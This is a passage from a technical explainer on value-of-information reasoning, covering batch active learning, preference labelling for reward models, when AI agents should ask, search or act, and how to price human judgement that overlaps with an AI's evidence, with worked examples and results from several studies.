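| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

These totals assume that the agent spaces the labels evenly. If it instead scores each document separately and takes the top three, it gets the middle document and its two neighbours. Each would give about 1 bit alone, but the neighbours are nearly redundant once the agent has the middle label, so the three together give only 1.02 bits and usually leave 511 possible cutoffs. Documents a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way down the ranking score lower on average, because the outer two would give only 0.81 bits each. Together, though, the three give 2 bits and leave 256 cutoffs. Near-duplicates get similar scores, so choosing the documents with the highest separate scores tends to select several near-duplicates.

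A joint score corrects this by measuring what the whole batch would reveal. BALD, a method from 2011, scores one example by the information its label would give about a model's parameters. BatchBALD, which Andreas Kirsch, Joost van Amersfoort and Yarin Gal introduced in 2019, scores a batch of b examples together:

H(y₁, …, y_b) − Σᵢ E[H(yᵢ given ω)]

Here y₁ to y_b are the unknown labels, ω stands for the parameters, and H is entropy. The first term is the joint uncertainty about the labels, which counts overlapping information only once. The second is the noise that would remain if the agent knew the parameters. Because the labels are independent given the parameters, the score is submodular, so an agent can build the batch greedily with the 63% guarantee.

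To choose ten examples from a pool of 1,000, greedy selection calculates about 10,000 joint scores. But calculating each score exactly requires summing over every combination of labels. Ten examples have 1,024 combinations if each has two possible labels, and ten billion if each has ten.

In *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021) sample label combinations and extend the samples each time they add an example to the batch. For large batches, their method, Batch-BALanCE, randomly draws a smaller set of candidates, favouring those with high scores. It then groups overlapping candidates into clusters and takes one from each.

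They also replace information gain with a score based on ECED. Information gain depends on the agent's sample of plausible models, and when Zhang and colleagues sampled neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, most had about the same accuracy and few were more accurate. Questions that distinguish between these networks may then do little to help find a better one. Batch-BALanCE links two networks only if their predictions differ on enough examples, and it lowers that threshold as accuracy improves, so the labels settle large disagreements first and finer ones later. On several benchmark datasets, the method performed well with both small and large batches, sometimes beating other methods by a large margin.

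### Choosing preference labels for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice when they collect preference labels. Each label records which of two responses a person preferred, and a reward model learns from these labels to predict what people prefer. Suppose a developer has several reward models that fit the existing labels equally well and must decide which pairs of responses people should compare next.

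| Chance that a person prefers the first response, by model | Uncertainty about the label (bits) | Information about which model is right (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in every model | 1.00 | 0 |
| 70% in every model | 0.88 | 0 |
| 90% in half of the models, 10% in the others | 1.00 | 0.53 |

A rule that picks the most uncertain labels can't distinguish the first pair from the third. It may use up the labeling budget on evenly matched responses, where people's choices are nearly random and no label would help choose between the models. BALD's score subtracts this noise, so it picks the third pair. If many users have sent similar prompts, the developer also needs to score the batch jointly, or it may contain the same disagreement many times.

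The grouping step in EC² can also reduce the number of labels needed. Two reward models may disagree about pairs that have no effect on how the developer will train the language model. Putting both models in the same group avoids paying people to settle that disagreement.

The number of labels a developer saves over random selection depends on how far one label implies others. In the document example, choosing well reduces the average from about 680 labels to ten. If each pair depended on a separate preference, and all the preferences were equally uncertain and important, no selection rule could beat random selection. A rule can also do worse than random selection, as three plausible ones did in the lottery experiment. A developer can check for this by labelling a random batch of the same size, training a second reward model on it, and comparing the two models on pairs left out of both training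 sets.

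## Ask the user, search the records, or act and be corrected

Preference labels help a developer train a model for many users, but a model working for one user often lacks facts about that person's task, such as which airport they prefer or which file they mean by "the latest". It can ask the user, search old messages and other records, or act on a guess and let the user correct the result. These methods often supply the same fact, so the value of asking depends on how much time and trouble the other two would take.

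The one-step rule of Dong and colleagues considers only asking and acting. The agent asks its most valuable question if the answer's value exceeds a fixed threshold, and otherwise acts. The agent is a language model that outputs its own probabilities for what the user might want.

One of their tests mixed two guessing games. A right guess was worth 1 for an animal and 10 for a patient's illness, so the same question could be worth its penalty in one game but not in the other. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's reported confidence was high enough. The researchers tuned these for each penalty, while their own agent needed no tuning.

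| Cost per question | Score of Dong and colleagues' agent | Score of the best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the agent lost 0.96 by asking questions, when it could have asked none and scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would gain on average from the questions it chose to ask, so this one probably overestimated the value of its questions. Its probabilities were also less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

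### Pricing a question by the errors it prevents

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate how much a question is worth to a simulated robot that has failed to pick up an object. The robot can choose a repair itself or ask a person what went wrong. A correct repair counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of 11 in total, because the robot has to undo it and start over. The person names the right cause 80% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. The other 15% of replies are unhelpful, and the robot falls back on its own diagnosis.

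If that diagnosis is right with probability p, acting on it costs 11 − 10p on average. Asking costs the fee plus 0.8 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11, which comes to 3 − 1.5p. The most the robot should pay for the answer is the difference:

highest price = 8 − 8.5p

We can get the same result another way. The answer raises the chance of a correct repair from p to 0.8 + 0.15p, and avoiding a wrong repair saves 10, so the answer is worth 10 times the increase in that chance.

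At a fee of 3, the robot should ask the user when its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. The threshold is 82% at a fee of 1 and 24% at a fee of 6. At a fee of 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to six open models that read both images and text. When the models had to diagnose failed lifts from images, they were right 31–34% of the time, less often than if they had always named the most common cause. A question was therefore worth asking only if it cost less than about 5. But three models asked every time, whether a question cost 1 or 10, and another asked in only 19–29% of cases even at a cost of 1. The models' stated confidence didn't show when to ask either, since one model reported 50 out of 100 for every failed lift and another always reported 100. Pathak and Krishna conclude that developers should base the decision to ask on measured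 accuracy and stated costs.

The robot could also read its own force sensors, for a penalty of 0.5. The readings raised one model's accuracy from 31.4% to 51.4% and cut its expected penalty from 7.9 to 6.4, including the 0.5 for the reading. The largest penalty at which a question is still worth asking then falls from 5.3 to 3.8, because the question has to improve on the sensor readings instead of a guess. For two of the six models, the readings didn't improve on the images alone, so the sensors could not replace a question.

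The value of an answer also depends on whether the agent understands it. At first, the simulated person named the cause in the same words as the robot's list of options. When the researchers switched to more natural replies, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%, though two of the four models tested held up. For an agent that is right 31.4% of the time unaided, a drop like this would cut the highest price worth paying for an answer from about 4.7 to 2.2, so a question that costs 3 would no longer be worth asking.

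### Acting first when the user can correct the result

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, introduce REVOIR, a method for language-model agents that allows for corrections. When a user asks an ambiguous question, it works as follows:

1. **Belief.** The model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It divides each score by the total to get a weight, and repeats this step after every message.
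2. **Value of asking.** The model drafts five clarifying questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it simulates the user's reply, revises the weights, drafts an answer and estimates how well that answer would serve the user. It averages these estimates and subtracts the cost of the exchange. Reading and writing are free up to a limit on the number of words.
3. **Value of acting.** The model drafts an answer straight away and scores it against the possible meanings. If the user can correct the answer, the model adds the expected score after a correction, minus the correction's cost, multiplied by the chance of a correction. It estimates this chance as one minus the largest weight.
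4. **Choice.** The model asks its best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose the most likely meaning has a probability of 0.6. An answer scores 1 if it fits what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't, and asking a question that settles the meaning subtracts 0.1 from the score. Asking then has an expected score of 0.9. Acting has an expected score of only 0.6 if the agent's answer ends the conversation, so the agent should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong answer, and the correction also subtracts 0.1, acting has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, so the agent should act.

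A correction supplies the same fact as the answer to a question, but the user has to give it only when the guess is wrong. If a correction means a loss of k and always leads to the right result, asking is worth at most (1 − p)k. In the example, that is 0.04, compared with 0.4 when the user can't correct the guess.

This assumes that users notice mistakes. Suppose they miss one in five, and each missed mistake loses the full value of 1. The average loss per mistake is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The value of asking rises to 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.112, so the agent should ask after all.

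### How REVOIR performed

The first benchmark, CondAmbigQA, consists of ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in a film that has several versions. A language model plays the user, and another scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. "Clarifications" are the agent's questions plus the user's corrections. For REVOIR and information gain, the two methods with adjustable word limits, the table uses the limits that gave the best score with corrections.

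| Method | Clarifications without corrections | Clarifications with corrections | Score without corrections | Score with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 3.6 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Information gain, minus costs | 5.3 | 6.9 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 11.9 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ReAct (reason in words, then ask or act) | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Only REVOIR needed fewer clarifications in total when corrections became possible, and it did so at six of the seven word limits tested. At the tightest limit, its total rose from 1.9 to 2.2. The scores are close together, from 0.49 for answering immediately to 0.62 for a model that has seen the right answer, so REVOIR's main advantage here is that it requires less effort from the user.

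More reasoning did not produce the same behaviour. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help.

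In the second benchmark, ADAPT, an agent prepares breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. These results are for new users.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 29% | 0 |
| Model trained to ask useful questions | 43% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 50% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 56% | 2.0 |

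Part of this gain comes from how these versions of REVOIR track the probability of each preference separately, rather than from the rule for asking. A version that tracked whole sets of preferences satisfied only 33% without examples, compared with 37% for ReAct.

All the users in these tests were simulated. REVOIR still did well when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its clarification requests with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". In a small check, human readers agreed with the simulated user's verdict on 72 of 89 answers, but on only 8 of the 18 it had rejected. Several of the disputed answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore miss mistakes that the simulated user corrects, which would make asking questions more valuable than the benchmark suggests.

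REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can reject two questions that would be useful together. On ADAPT, it had to ask all its questions before starting work.

### When to stop searching and ask

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, add the option of searching. In their main example, an agent handles a purchase for a manager but doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. Old orders contain this fact with probability p. If they do, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

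q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The numerator is the probability that the fact is in the records, the first k searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches fail, whether or not the fact is there. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After five failures, the next search has a 2% chance.

Suppose the agent has nothing else to do. Each period of delay lowers its payoff by w, and each search lowers it by s. A question lowers it by κ for the interruption and η for the person's time in answering. The person is available in any period with probability a, so a reply takes 1/a periods on average. Asking a question therefore lowers the payoff by κ + η + w/a on average.

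Another search costs s + w, including the delay, and has a chance q(k) of making the question unnecessary. If the agent can't search after asking, it should ask as soon as

κ + η + w/a < (s + w) / q(k)

This is the earlier rule for asking now or waiting, with a chance of success that falls after each failure. The next table gives the highest interruption fee κ at which the agent should ask, using w = η = 1, s = 0.1 and a = 0.5.

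| Failed searches | Chance that the next succeeds | Highest fee if asking ends the search | Highest fee if the search can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.67 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 21% | 2.13 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 14% | 5.07 | 5.96 |
| 3 | 8% | 10.93 | 11.72 |
| 4 | 4% | 22.67 | 23.00 |
| 5 | 2% | 46.13 | 46.13 |

The acceptable fee rises with each failure because searching becomes a worse alternative. The last column comes from the model that Wang and colleagues use, in which the agent can keep searching while it waits for an answer and withdraw the question if it finds the fact. This option makes it worth asking earlier.

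The best policy has one threshold for asking and another for giving up the search. The number of failures before the agent asks depends on the interruption fee. At a fee of 1 the agent asks immediately, and at a fee of 8 it asks after three failures. Once it has asked, it can't recover that fee, so a successful search saves only the person's answering time and the rest of the wait. While the person is unavailable, the agent should search if

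q(k) × (η + w/a) > s

With these numbers, it stops after five failures, whatever the interruption fee was. An agent with a fee of 1 therefore asks first and keeps searching, while an agent with a fee of 60 searches six times, asks, and then waits.

### Why other work can favour an earlier question

An agent can have more reason to ask early when it has other work to do. Suppose one search shows whether the records contain the fact, and there is a 50% chance that they do. Delay, interrupting and answering each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is available half the time.

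| Work that doesn't need the missing fact | Expected cost of searching first | Expected cost of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has no other work, it should search first, because it would be idle while it waited for a reply. If it has other work, asking first lowers the total cost, because the agent can do that work while the person answers, whereas searching would delay it. This is true even though asking first raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

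This result depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. When an agent with other work asks first, it searches the records only if the person turns out to be unavailable, and it withdraws the question if it finds the fact. If asking ruled out a later search, asking first would cost 4.00, and the agent should search first.

In wider tests with repeated searches, an extra period of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of settings. Letting agents withdraw questions lowered the cost in every setting, by 1.9–6.6% on average. Penalising agents for how often they ask could therefore make them less efficient.

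### When several agents share one person

Suppose two agents are waiting for the same person to answer a question. One loses 4 units of value per period of delay, and the other loses 1. Neither can find its missing fact in the records, and neither has other work. The person is available half the time and answers one question per period. The person should answer the more urgent question first, which makes the other agent wait two more periods on average and lose 2 units of value.

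Wang and colleagues call this extra cost the pairwise price of shared attention. It is the expected cost when two tasks share one person, minus the cost when each has its own person. When both agents can only wait, the price is the smaller of the two delay costs divided by *a*. It can be lower if the agents have other work, because both answers may arrive before either agent needs them.

An agent that considers only its own task ignores this cost. In one of the paper's case studies, four agents each lose 1 per period of delay. The person is available a quarter of the time, and answering costs 0.5. A first search costs 1.5 and succeeds 24% of the time. While an agent's question is waiting, a search saves that agent 0.24 × (0.5 + 4) = 1.08 on average, which is less than the search costs. But a successful search also frees the person for the other three agents. If they can only wait for answers,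 this saves them 3 × 4 = 12, which raises the search's average saving to 0.24 × 16.5 = 3.96, more than it costs.

Nor can the person always choose the best question to answer by giving each one a separate priority score. Suppose the person is always available, and these three agents have no other work:

| Agent | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
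| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected loss of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, for an expected loss of 7.36 instead of 7.65. A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free to help C next. In random sets of three tasks, the third task reversed the order of the other two only 2% of the time, and changed the best decision 0.8% of the time.

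Solving the whole problem exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. The Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves each task alone and each pair of tasks together, then adds the individual and pairwise costs to estimate the total cost. At each step, it chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

The policy is optimal when no more than two facts are missing. If only the person can supply the remaining facts, its cost is at most twice the minimum. No fixed multiple is guaranteed while searches can still succeed, but in simulations of 864 sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the minimum and was 1.87% above it in the worst case.

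| Alternative | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|
| Never search, and ask the most urgent question first | 18% |
| Never search, and ask in random order | 31% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 29% |
| Plan each task well, but ignore shared attention | 1% |

Most of the saving over the simple rules therefore comes from planning each task well. Accounting for the person's shared attention adds little in such small sets, but it helps more as more agents compete for it. With 48 tasks, doing so saved 12%.

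The policy needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. Setting availability 20 percentage points too low raised the average cost to 0.74% above the minimum, and the worst case to 10.3%. In that test, the policy that ignored shared attention did better on average.

The researchers also had AI agents running gpt-6.1-sol choose suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, pricing shared attention saved 11% on average. The average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely, but the mathematical model predicted a similar 9%. When the person was always available, the saving was 0–2%.

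### Setting the highest price for a question

In Wang and colleagues' model, answers and successful searches are always right, and an agent can't act on a guess. REVOIR allows guesses and corrections but doesn't include record searches. We can combine the two approaches to estimate the value of asking a single question.

Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is right, p′ the chance after the user answers, and L the average cost of a mistake. Compared with acting on the guess, an answer saves G = (p′ − p)L. Suppose a search costs d, including any delay, and has a chance q of finding the same answer. The agent has three alternatives to asking now:

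- **Act on the guess.** Asking is better if the question costs less than G.
- **Search, and ask if the search fails.** Asking now is better if the question costs less than d/q.
- **Search, and act on the guess if the search fails.** Asking now is better if the question costs less than d + (1 − q)G.

The limit for searching and then guessing is a weighted average of G and d/q, so it can't be lower than both. Therefore

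highest price = the smaller of (p′ − p)L and d/q

An agent or its developer can apply this in six steps:

1. Estimate p and p′ from past cases, not from the model's stated confidence. Measure p′ after the agent has interpreted the reply, since it may misread a correct one.
2. Estimate L as the cost of correcting a mistake times the chance that the user notices it, plus the cost of an unnoticed mistake times the chance that the user doesn't.
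3. Estimate d and q for the best available search.
4. Calculate the highest price.
5. Add up what the question would cost, including the interruption, the time to answer, any time the agent would spend idle, and the delay to other questions for the same person. Ask if the total is below the highest price.
6. Recalculate after each failed search and whenever the agent's other work changes.

Suppose a travel agent doesn't know whether its user wants a refundable fare. We can measure all losses in minutes of the user's time. The agent's guess is right 60% of the time, and an answer from the user would raise this to 95%. The user would notice 90% of mistakes and spend 20 minutes on each, while an unnoticed mistake would be as bad as losing 200 minutes. The average loss per mistake is therefore 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38 minutes. An answer makes a mistake 35 percentage points less likely, so it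 saves an average of 0.35 × 38 = 13.3 minutes.

Searching past bookings takes 2 minutes and finds the preference 30% of the time, so d/q, the limit for asking first, is 6.7 minutes. If the question takes 4 minutes of the user's attention and the agent has other work to do while it waits, it should ask now. If the question would also delay three other agents by 1 minute each, the total is 7 minutes, so the agent should search first. If the search fails and there is nowhere else to look, the limit rises to 13.3 minutes and the agent should ask.

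The formula understates the value of asking early when the agent can keep searching while it waits for a reply. It also evaluates each question separately. If two missing facts are useful only together, the agent should compare the value of having both with the burden of obtaining both.

### Signs that an agent asks too much, too little or too late

The number of questions a system asks is weak evidence by itself of whether it asks too often, since asking more can be justified when the system has other work to do while it waits or can withdraw a question. A developer can learn more from what happens after each question or guess.

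| What the logs show | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Answers almost always confirm the agent's guess, and mistakes would be cheap | Asks too much |
| Users often point to a record that the agent could have searched cheaply | Searches too little before asking |
| Mistakes cost users more than questions would have | Asks too little |
| Answers often force the agent to redo work | Asks too late |
| The agent asks just as often when questions become more expensive | Ignores the cost of asking |

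Developers can also test an agent by removing facts from complete instructions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) run several trials without each fact to see whether the agent still succeeds. If every trial fails, the agent needs the fact and should look for it or ask. If every trial succeeds, the agent probably doesn't need to ask about it. They found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and Gemini models too little.

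Pu and colleagues also measure the gain in performance per question. On one benchmark, the ability to ask questions raised success rates by 11–32 percentage points when one fact was missing, and by 27–42 points when two were missing. But an average can hide wasted questions. If three questions together raise success by 30 points, the average gain is 10 points per question, even if the third added nothing. To check, a developer can rerun the task without the last answer and see whether the result changes.

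*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing by giving agents a missing fact at fixed points during a task. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a tool-use benchmark.

| When the agent received the fact | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
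| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal should ask almost immediately. It has more time to find a missing data source, perhaps because exploring can partly make up for the gap. Late answers were sometimes worse than no answer, though the samples were small.

The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task had something missing, so the 52% doesn't establish Gulati and colleagues' claim that GPT-5.2 asks too much. The timing is better evidence of a problem, because the first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude, by which point learning the goal had lost most of its value.

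## How much to pay for human judgement that overlaps with the AI's evidence

When an agent asks a user which fare they want, only the user knows the answer for certain. A person and an AI can both assess many other questions, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or whether an insurance claim is fraudulent. The agent already has the AI's judgement on these, so it should pay at most the marginal value of the person's judgement, v(human, AI) − v(AI).

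How much to pay for a person's judgement depends on how often they share the AI's mistakes, as well as on how accurate they are. In the running example at high stakes, the judgement of a person who is right 90% of the time is worth 60 to an agent with no other source. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, so its judgement alone is worth 80. If the two make errors independently, the agent should hold back when they disagree, and the person's judgement adds 4. If the person is wrong in half of the cases where the AI is wrong, their judgement adds nothing, because the AI is then right in 75% of the disagreements and the agent does no better by holding back. Someone who is right only 88% of the time but never makes the AI's mistakes would add 3.

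### A model of shared evidence

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) attributes this overlap to shared cues, such as test results or observations. In the paper's main model, a person and an AI both estimate an unknown number by averaging the cues they have seen from a common pool. Each cue equals the true number plus an independent error, and all cues are equally reliable. The loss is the square of the final error.

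The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has:

λ = (cues that both have) / (cues that the AI has)

If the person's estimate has precision τ_H and the AI's has precision τ_A, the AI's estimate adds new information with precision

(1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

The precision of the best combined estimate is the sum of this figure, τ_H, and the precision of what everyone knew at the start. Amin and colleagues use the result to value an AI for a person who already has an opinion. The same result gives the price of the person's opinion for an agent that already has the AI.

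In the earlier repair bill example, the starting uncertainty has variance 100. The person has 12 cues, which together give an estimate with an error variance of 100, so the person's judgement is worth 50 on its own. The AI also has 12 cues and shares 4 of them with the person, so λ is 1/3. Measured in units of the starting precision, τ_H and τ_A are both 1, and the person's judgement adds a precision of (4/9) / (1 − 1/9) = 0.5 to the AI's evidence. The expected loss is 50 with the AI alone and 100 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 40 with the best combined estimate, so the agent should pay at most 10 for the person's judgement.

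The table shows what happens as the AI gets more cues while λ stays at 1/3. The last column is for the case where whoever combines the two estimates treats their errors as independent.

| AI's cues | Cues shared with the person | Expected loss with AI alone | Value added by the person, combined correctly | Value added by the person, overlap ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 66.7 | 21.9 | 21.3 |
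| 12 | 4 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| 24 | 8 | 33.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 36 | 12 | 25.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

The person is equally accurate in every row. An agent that ignored the overlap would also pay too much. With 24 cues, it would expect the person's judgement to add 8.3 but would gain nothing after combining the two estimates as if they were independent.

The agent can learn more from the same person by asking for their evidence as well as their conclusion. When the AI has 24 cues, it and the person have 28 different cues between them. Averaging all 28 would cut the expected loss from 33.3 to 30, so the person's evidence is worth 3.3, more than twice as much as their estimate alone.

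### Why the overlap coefficient can stay the same while the price falls

Amin and colleagues argue that λ depends mainly on the field of work and changes little from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose an AI could in principle use a large pool of cues, and the person already knows a third of them. If each new model draws more cues at random from that pool, the person will always know about a third of the model's cues.

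However, λ measures the overlap as a share of the AI's cues. In the table, the share of the *person's* cues that the AI also has rises from a sixth to all, which is why the price falls to zero. The correlation between the person's errors and the AI's rises too, because in this model it equals λ√(τ_A/τ_H). It is 0.33 when the AI has 12 cues and 0.47 when it has 24. An agent that measured the correlation with an older model therefore needs to measure it again.

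The result also depends on the pool staying the same. Amin and colleagues note that λ can change if AI systems gain access to new kinds of data or if people change what they pay attention to. They leave measuring the coefficient in real settings to future work, so its stability has so far been established only for random sampling and not observed in practice.

### When a useful judgement has no value alone

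Amin and colleagues prove that a source's marginal value can be any multiple of its standalone value, including zero. They illustrate this with a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, with independent errors. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease if the other's result is unknown, and an 83.1% chance if the other flags them too.

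Suppose treating a sick patient gains 1 and treating a healthy one loses 1. Among 100,000 patients, the doctor alone would flag 70 sick people and 999 healthy ones, so treating everyone the doctor flagged would do more harm than good. The AI alone would be no better. But 49 sick people and about 10 healthy ones would be flagged by both, so treating only those patients would gain about 39. An agent that priced the doctor's opinion by its standalone value would pay nothing for it.

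At the other extreme, an AI may only summarise the X-ray that an expert has already read. The summary could be valuable to someone without training but almost worthless to the expert.

### Three patterns as AI improves

A person who combined the two sources correctly could never do worse with the AI's estimate than without it. Amin and colleagues therefore also model a person with correlation neglect, who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence and so counts the shared cues twice. For this person, the benefit of the AI's estimate is its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it.

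The arrangement with the lowest expected loss depends on λ and on how good the AI is. These are the results when the person's estimate is as precise as the starting information, as in the repair bill.

| Overlap coefficient | Weak AI | Better AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Person with AI | Person with AI | AI alone |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
| Above 0.75 | Person alone | Person alone, until the AI is more precise than the person | AI alone |

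The boundary at 0.5 applies to any person, while the upper boundary rises with the person's expertise. When λ is 2/3, an AI with fewer than 8 cues makes the person with 12 cues worse off. The two work best together when the AI has between 8 and about 13 cues. With more cues than that, the AI does better alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. Their conclusion holds only if the AI can also observe enough of the evidence. Suppose λ is again 1/3, but no AI can observe half of the person's 12 cues, and the AI can observe 18 cues in total. Once it has all 18, it can't improve further without new kinds of data. The person's judgement still adds 4.3, or 3.3 if whoever combines the estimates ignores the overlap. An agent should therefore ask what the person can observe that the AI can't, and how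 long that will remain true.

### How people handle repeated evidence

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people notice when several messages repeat the same evidence. Participants estimated unknown quantities, such as the number of items in an imaginary container, from the estimates of four computers. They all received computer A's estimate and three other messages. Each message was another computer's estimate in one group, and the average of that estimate and computer A's in the other.

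The second group could have recovered each of the other computers' estimates by doubling a message and subtracting A's estimate. Someone who averaged the four messages would give computer A 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. In one round of a version that allowed negative numbers, the four estimates were 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5, while the messages averaged 442. The median answer was 75 in the group with separate estimates and 208.5 in the group with overlapping ones.

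The researchers scored each person's neglect from 0, for fully correcting the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it.

| Version | People in each group | Median neglect, overlapping messages | Median neglect, separate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 47 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Stakes tripled | 47 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Market | 144 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Negative numbers allowed | 48 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Simpler information | 47 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

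Larger rewards made no difference, and people did not improve over ten rounds. There were also large differences between people that the median does not show. When Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with two types of participant, about 17% corrected for the overlap almost completely, while the other 83% had an average neglect of 0.79.

The results from the simpler version suggest that people can correct for overlap when they notice it. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* also reports that drawing people's attention to the correlation and the underlying estimates had large effects. An agent that asks for someone's judgement should therefore tell them which evidence the AI has already used.

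Participants did not have to buy their messages, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would overpay for redundant ones. Students did pay in the coloured-ball experiment of Aycinena and colleagues, but it doesn't show this either, because each ball was an independent draw and there was no overlap to neglect.

### What radiologists add to an AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the overlap and how people handle it. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as doctors' notes and laboratory results. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, used only the X-ray. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without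 the AI. The researchers compared every assessment with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, which is a good benchmark but not proof of what the patient had.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance of ranking a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The radiologists' assessments still added information to the AI's prediction. A formula that combined the prediction with the assessment of a radiologist who had seen the history, but not the prediction, scored 0.88.

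They did not achieve this gain when they saw the AI's prediction and combined the evidence themselves. The average gap between their assessments and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced the average error by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much the radiologists' beliefs changed in response to the AI. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came largely from the same X-ray. They also gave the prediction only about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent. The researchers then grouped the assessments by how neglecting the overlap should affect accuracy. The error, measured as the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict of 0 or 1, averaged 0.22.

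| Predicted effect of seeing the AI | Share of assessments | Actual change in error | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Could help or harm | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Harms | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual gains and losses cancel out almost exactly, whereas an ideal reader would have cut the average error by about 0.08, or a third. 48% of radiologists improved with the AI, but neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

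The study also estimates when a radiologist's time is worth paying for. A reading cost about $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case of airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) by itself. At $100, readings would have to prevent one miss, or the equivalent in false alarms, for every ten patients to cover their cost. As the cost of a miss rises, the best policy involves radiologists in up to 51% of cases, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the best policy would involve them in more cases, though at $10,000 per miss the AI should still decide 21% by itself.

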